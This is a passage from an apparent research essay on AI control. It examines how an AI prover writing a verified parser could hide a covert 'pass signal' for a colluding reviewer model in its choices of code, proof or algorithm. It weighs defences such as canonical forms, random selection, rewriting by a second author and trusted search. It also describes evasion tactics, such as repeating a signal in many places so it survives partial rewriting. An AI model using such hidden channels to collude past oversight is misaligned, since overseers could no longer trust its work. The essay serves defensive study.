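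Requiring one particular answer can also make an easy problem hard. *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (Aaronson, Gur and Li, 2026) discusses the task of finding a 1 in a string of N digits, at least half of which are 1s. Looking at random places takes at most two tries on average. An algorithm that has to find the same 1 nearly every time needs a number of looks that grows at least as fast as √N, even on a quantum computer. For a million digits, that is on the order of 1,000. The paper also constructs a problem for which the number of looks rises from a constant to something proportional to N. These results only count looks at an input, so they don't measure how hard it would be to produce a canonical parser, but they suggest that producing the one designated parser may be far harder than producing any good parser.

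*Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) identifies some practical problems for which checking the canonical answer takes less time than finding any answer. One is linear programming, which means finding the best plan under constraints such as a fixed budget. If the parser contained a table of settings calculated this way, the engineers could demand the canonical table, which would remove the prover's choice of which valid table to supply.

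### Canonical forms for code and proofs

The surface layer is the easiest to standardise. A trusted program could delete the comments, replace helper function names with numbers and put the declarations in a fixed order. The order would have to depend on what the declarations state, because sorting them by their original names would let the prover control the order. The company could then run the checker again and give this version to the reviewer. The maintainers would lose the original names and comments, but another author could write new ones.

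*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies the same idea to messages between AI agents and finds that a fixed format removes choices of layout and order. If M acceptable messages with different meanings remain, and no fixed rule picks one, the sender can still convey log₂ M bits by choosing among them.

A complete canonical form would also have to reduce any two programs with the same behaviour to the same text, and no program can do this in general. Given a correct parser A and any program P, we can build a parser B that first runs P for as many steps as the input file has bytes. If P finishes within that limit, B returns a wrong record. Otherwise, B does what A does. B therefore behaves like A on every file exactly when P never finishes. If a tool could compute canonical forms, we could compare those of A and B to tell whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved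 in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

This matters less for the parser than it may seem. If the specification also fixes the error messages, every parser that passes the check gives the same output for every file, so the overseers only need a rule for picking one. They could go through every possible pair of parser and proof, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and keep the first pair that passed. This would leave the prover no choice, and the search would end eventually if a valid pair existed. But there are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters drawn from 64 symbols, which is far too many to search. The chosen parser might also perform badly, since the shortest code is often slow.

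Proofs also have a candidate for a canonical form, the normal form with all detours removed, but it can be enormously longer than the original proof. Suppose a proof contains one basic lemma and a chain of 30 more, each of which uses the previous one twice. Writing out each lemma wherever it is used produces 2³⁰ (more than a billion) copies of the basic lemma. In first-order logic, the worst-case length is a tower of powers of two, which grows faster than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. As Nikolaou's experiments showed, the result might still not be canonical.

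Requiring the shortest proof, with alphabetical order breaking ties, would be a more useful standard, but a checker can confirm only that a proof is valid, not that it is the shortest. Nobody knows how close the 76,000-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is to the minimum. Overseers could have several provers compete to write the shortest proof, which would discourage padding but still leave each prover many ways to write a short one.

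### Which hardness assumptions still stand

Some of these limits and guarantees depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and AI overturned several such assumptions in the autumn of 2026. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether simple logical conditions on n true-or-false variables can all hold at once. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c above zero.

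In October, OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

multiplied by a factor that grows only moderately with the size of the input. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary proof in 18 pages.

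Any argument that relies on this hypothesis to show that finding shortest proofs must take exponential time therefore no longer works. Shortest proofs may still be hard to find. Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, and that the new algorithm gives no improvement for several other famous NP-complete problems. The weaker claim that no efficient general method exists depends only on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient solution. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow counts P ≠ NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

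Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That covers any input that could fit in a computer, so the algorithm has no practical effect.

Checking a problem's canonical answer is still faster than solving the problem, but by less than before. 3-SUM, one of the problems that Goemans and colleagues studied, asks for three numbers on a list of n that add up to zero. Researchers had long believed that solving it takes about n² time. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Anthropic has reduced this to n^1.9992, while checking the canonical answer takes only about n^1.5. For linear programming with d variables and constraints, checking takes about d² time, and solving takes about as long as multiplying two large matrices.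 Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a new multiplication method with an exponent of about 2.25. At that exponent, with 10,000 variables and constraints, checking would still be about ten times as fast as solving, ignoring constant factors.

The cryptographic assumptions are harder to judge. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but they said the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were safe from these weaknesses. The theorem of Lepinski and colleagues still holds, because it is conditional on the existence of trapdoor permutations. Building their protocol, however, would require a permutation that is actually secure, and the best-known candidate, RSA, belongs to the older generation of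 cryptography. Broken cryptography would also hinder colluding models, since the methods for hiding messages with keys depend on similar assumptions.

No algorithm can put every program into canonical form, and normalising a proof can make it explosively larger. Both results are theorems that don't depend on such assumptions, so none of these discoveries affects them.

### Letting chance choose

Overseers could also take the choice away from the prover by making it at random. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a way to narrow many solutions down to one without listing them first. Suppose a puzzle has four solutions: 000, 011, 101 and 111. The verifier creates a random condition by tossing a coin for each of the three positions to decide whether to include it, then tossing again to decide whether the included digits must have an even or an odd sum. Two such conditions might work out as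 follows:

1. The first two digits must have an odd sum. This rules out 000 and 111.
2. The first digit by itself must be odd. This rules out 011 and leaves 101.

The prover now has to submit 101. Each solution has a one in four chance of meeting both conditions. For these four solutions the chances are independent, so the probability that exactly one survives is

4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³ = 27/64,

or about 42 percent. If the verifier draws ten fresh pairs of conditions, the chance that at least one pair leaves a single solution is 99.6 percent. A verifier that doesn't know how many solutions there are can try different numbers of conditions. For the right number, the chance of leaving exactly one is always at least one in eight.

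But the verifier can't easily tell when this has happened. It can check that 101 meets the conditions, but not that every other solution fails. About 32 percent of the time no solution survives, so the prover can submit nothing and claim that none survived, even when one did. The procedure also doesn't make the surviving solution easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that Valiant and Vazirani used it to show that hard problems can stay hard when they have only one solution.

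Random conditions on the parser's text would achieve very little, because there are endlessly many valid artifacts. A prover could meet 20 conditions by trying about a million small variations of the file, and still include its signal. Random selection is more useful when the list of options is short. If the engineers know four suitable algorithms, the prover's choice among them could carry two bits. The engineers can remove those two bits by picking an algorithm at random and requesting a parser that uses it, although the prover would still choose how to write the parser. Asking one prover for eight parsers and picking one at random would not help, because the prover could put the same signal in all eight.

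### Giving the artifact to another author

Overseers can rewrite an artifact to investigate a bad approval, but they can also rewrite artifacts routinely, before any reviewer sees them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe several earlier cryptographic designs in which an intermediary, sometimes called a reverse firewall, re-randomises each message sent between the parties. The intermediary can destroy a hidden message without finding it. Hopper and colleagues showed that no method of hiding messages works against a warden who can replace each message with a fresh honest one.

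Proofs are well suited to this treatment because any proof of a theorem is as good as any other. The company can give a second prover the finished code and the theorem, then keep the second proof and delete the first, so that no signal in the first proof reaches anyone. The shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people and AI can rewrite even a proof of 17 million lines. But that rewrite would not have been independent enough for this purpose, because Claude worked on both versions.

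The second prover can also choose among valid artifacts, so the overseers have replaced one untrusted author with another. This helps only if the second prover is less likely to cooperate with the reviewer, for instance because it comes from a different developer and doesn't know who will review its work.

A partial rewrite is much weaker than a complete one, because a prover that expected it could repeat a one-bit signal in, say, 20 places. If the rewriter had a 90 percent chance of removing each copy, independently of the others, at least one copy would still survive 88 percent of the time. Overseers would do better to replace one layer completely than to make many changes throughout the artifact.

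Another author could rewrite the parser's code, replacing its surface and structure. The algorithm would remain unless the new author worked from the specification alone, which would make the first parser unnecessary. The rewritten code would need a new proof. It would probably still crash on a small hostile file, but the reviewer would now judge it without a pass signal in its surface or structure. To stop start signals as well, the company would have to publish only the rewritten source, since the models that maintain the parser may read whatever the company releases.

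A fixed program could shorten proofs without adding any choices of its own, by deleting unused lemmas and using Lean's automation to fill in routine steps. But it would keep most of the prover's argument, and two different proofs would usually shrink to two different results.

### AI as a guide for a trusted search

David Dalrymple suggests using AI inside algorithms whose speed depends on good guesses but whose correctness doesn't. One example is branch and bound, which looks for the best option and skips groups of options that can't beat the best one so far. Another is an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. Dalrymple thinks AIs in this role would have a rather ineffective channel for coordinating with one another.

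Suppose the parser runs ten independent checks on each file header, and the engineers want the order that rejects a fixed set of bad files in the fewest steps. There are 3,628,800 possible orders. The AI proposes one, and a trusted search program counts its steps. The program then builds other orders check by check, and abandons each one as soon as it is certain to need more steps than the best complete order so far. The search would be slow after a bad proposal, but a good one could eliminate most of the work. The program always finds the best order and settles ties alphabetically, so the AI's proposal has no effect on which order it returns.

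This works only if the search runs to the end. If the program stopped at the first acceptable order, the AI's guesses would determine which one it found, and the prover could again choose among them. If the program ran out of time, a bad guess could determine whether it produced a result, which would reveal one bit. The running time could also carry information, unless the overseers released every result on a fixed schedule.

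A search this thorough is feasible for ten header checks but not for a whole parser. The company could instead use a parser generator, a conventional program that uses fixed rules to turn a formal description of a file format into code. If the engineers wrote the description, the prover would have no influence on the code. An AI could still suggest steps to the program that searches for the correctness proof, and the engineers could delete the proof afterwards. This would remove all three layers of choice, but it works only for formats that the generator's language can describe, and the resulting code may be slower than a parser written specifically for that format. Most other software has no comparable generator.

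### Choices that users need

If the company uses an AI-written parser but replaces its proof and standardises its names, comments and structure, the prover will still have chosen the algorithm. One parser might read a file piece by piece and run on a cheap phone, while another loads the whole file into memory and runs faster on a large server. A canonical form should not erase that difference, because different users need different parsers.

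The engineers can turn some of these choices into requirements. If the specification had limited how much memory the parser could request, the prover would have had one less choice, and a parser that tried to reserve several exabytes because of a false file header would have failed the check. But every extra requirement takes work and can itself be wrong, and specifying every detail would amount to writing the program.

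If three algorithms still met all the requirements, the prover's choice among them could carry almost 1.6 bits, more than enough for a pass signal. The engineers could make that choice themselves if they knew all three. But one reason to use an AI prover is that it may find a better algorithm than any the engineers had thought of. They can't list that algorithm beforehand, so someone will have to judge it on its merits after the prover has chosen it.
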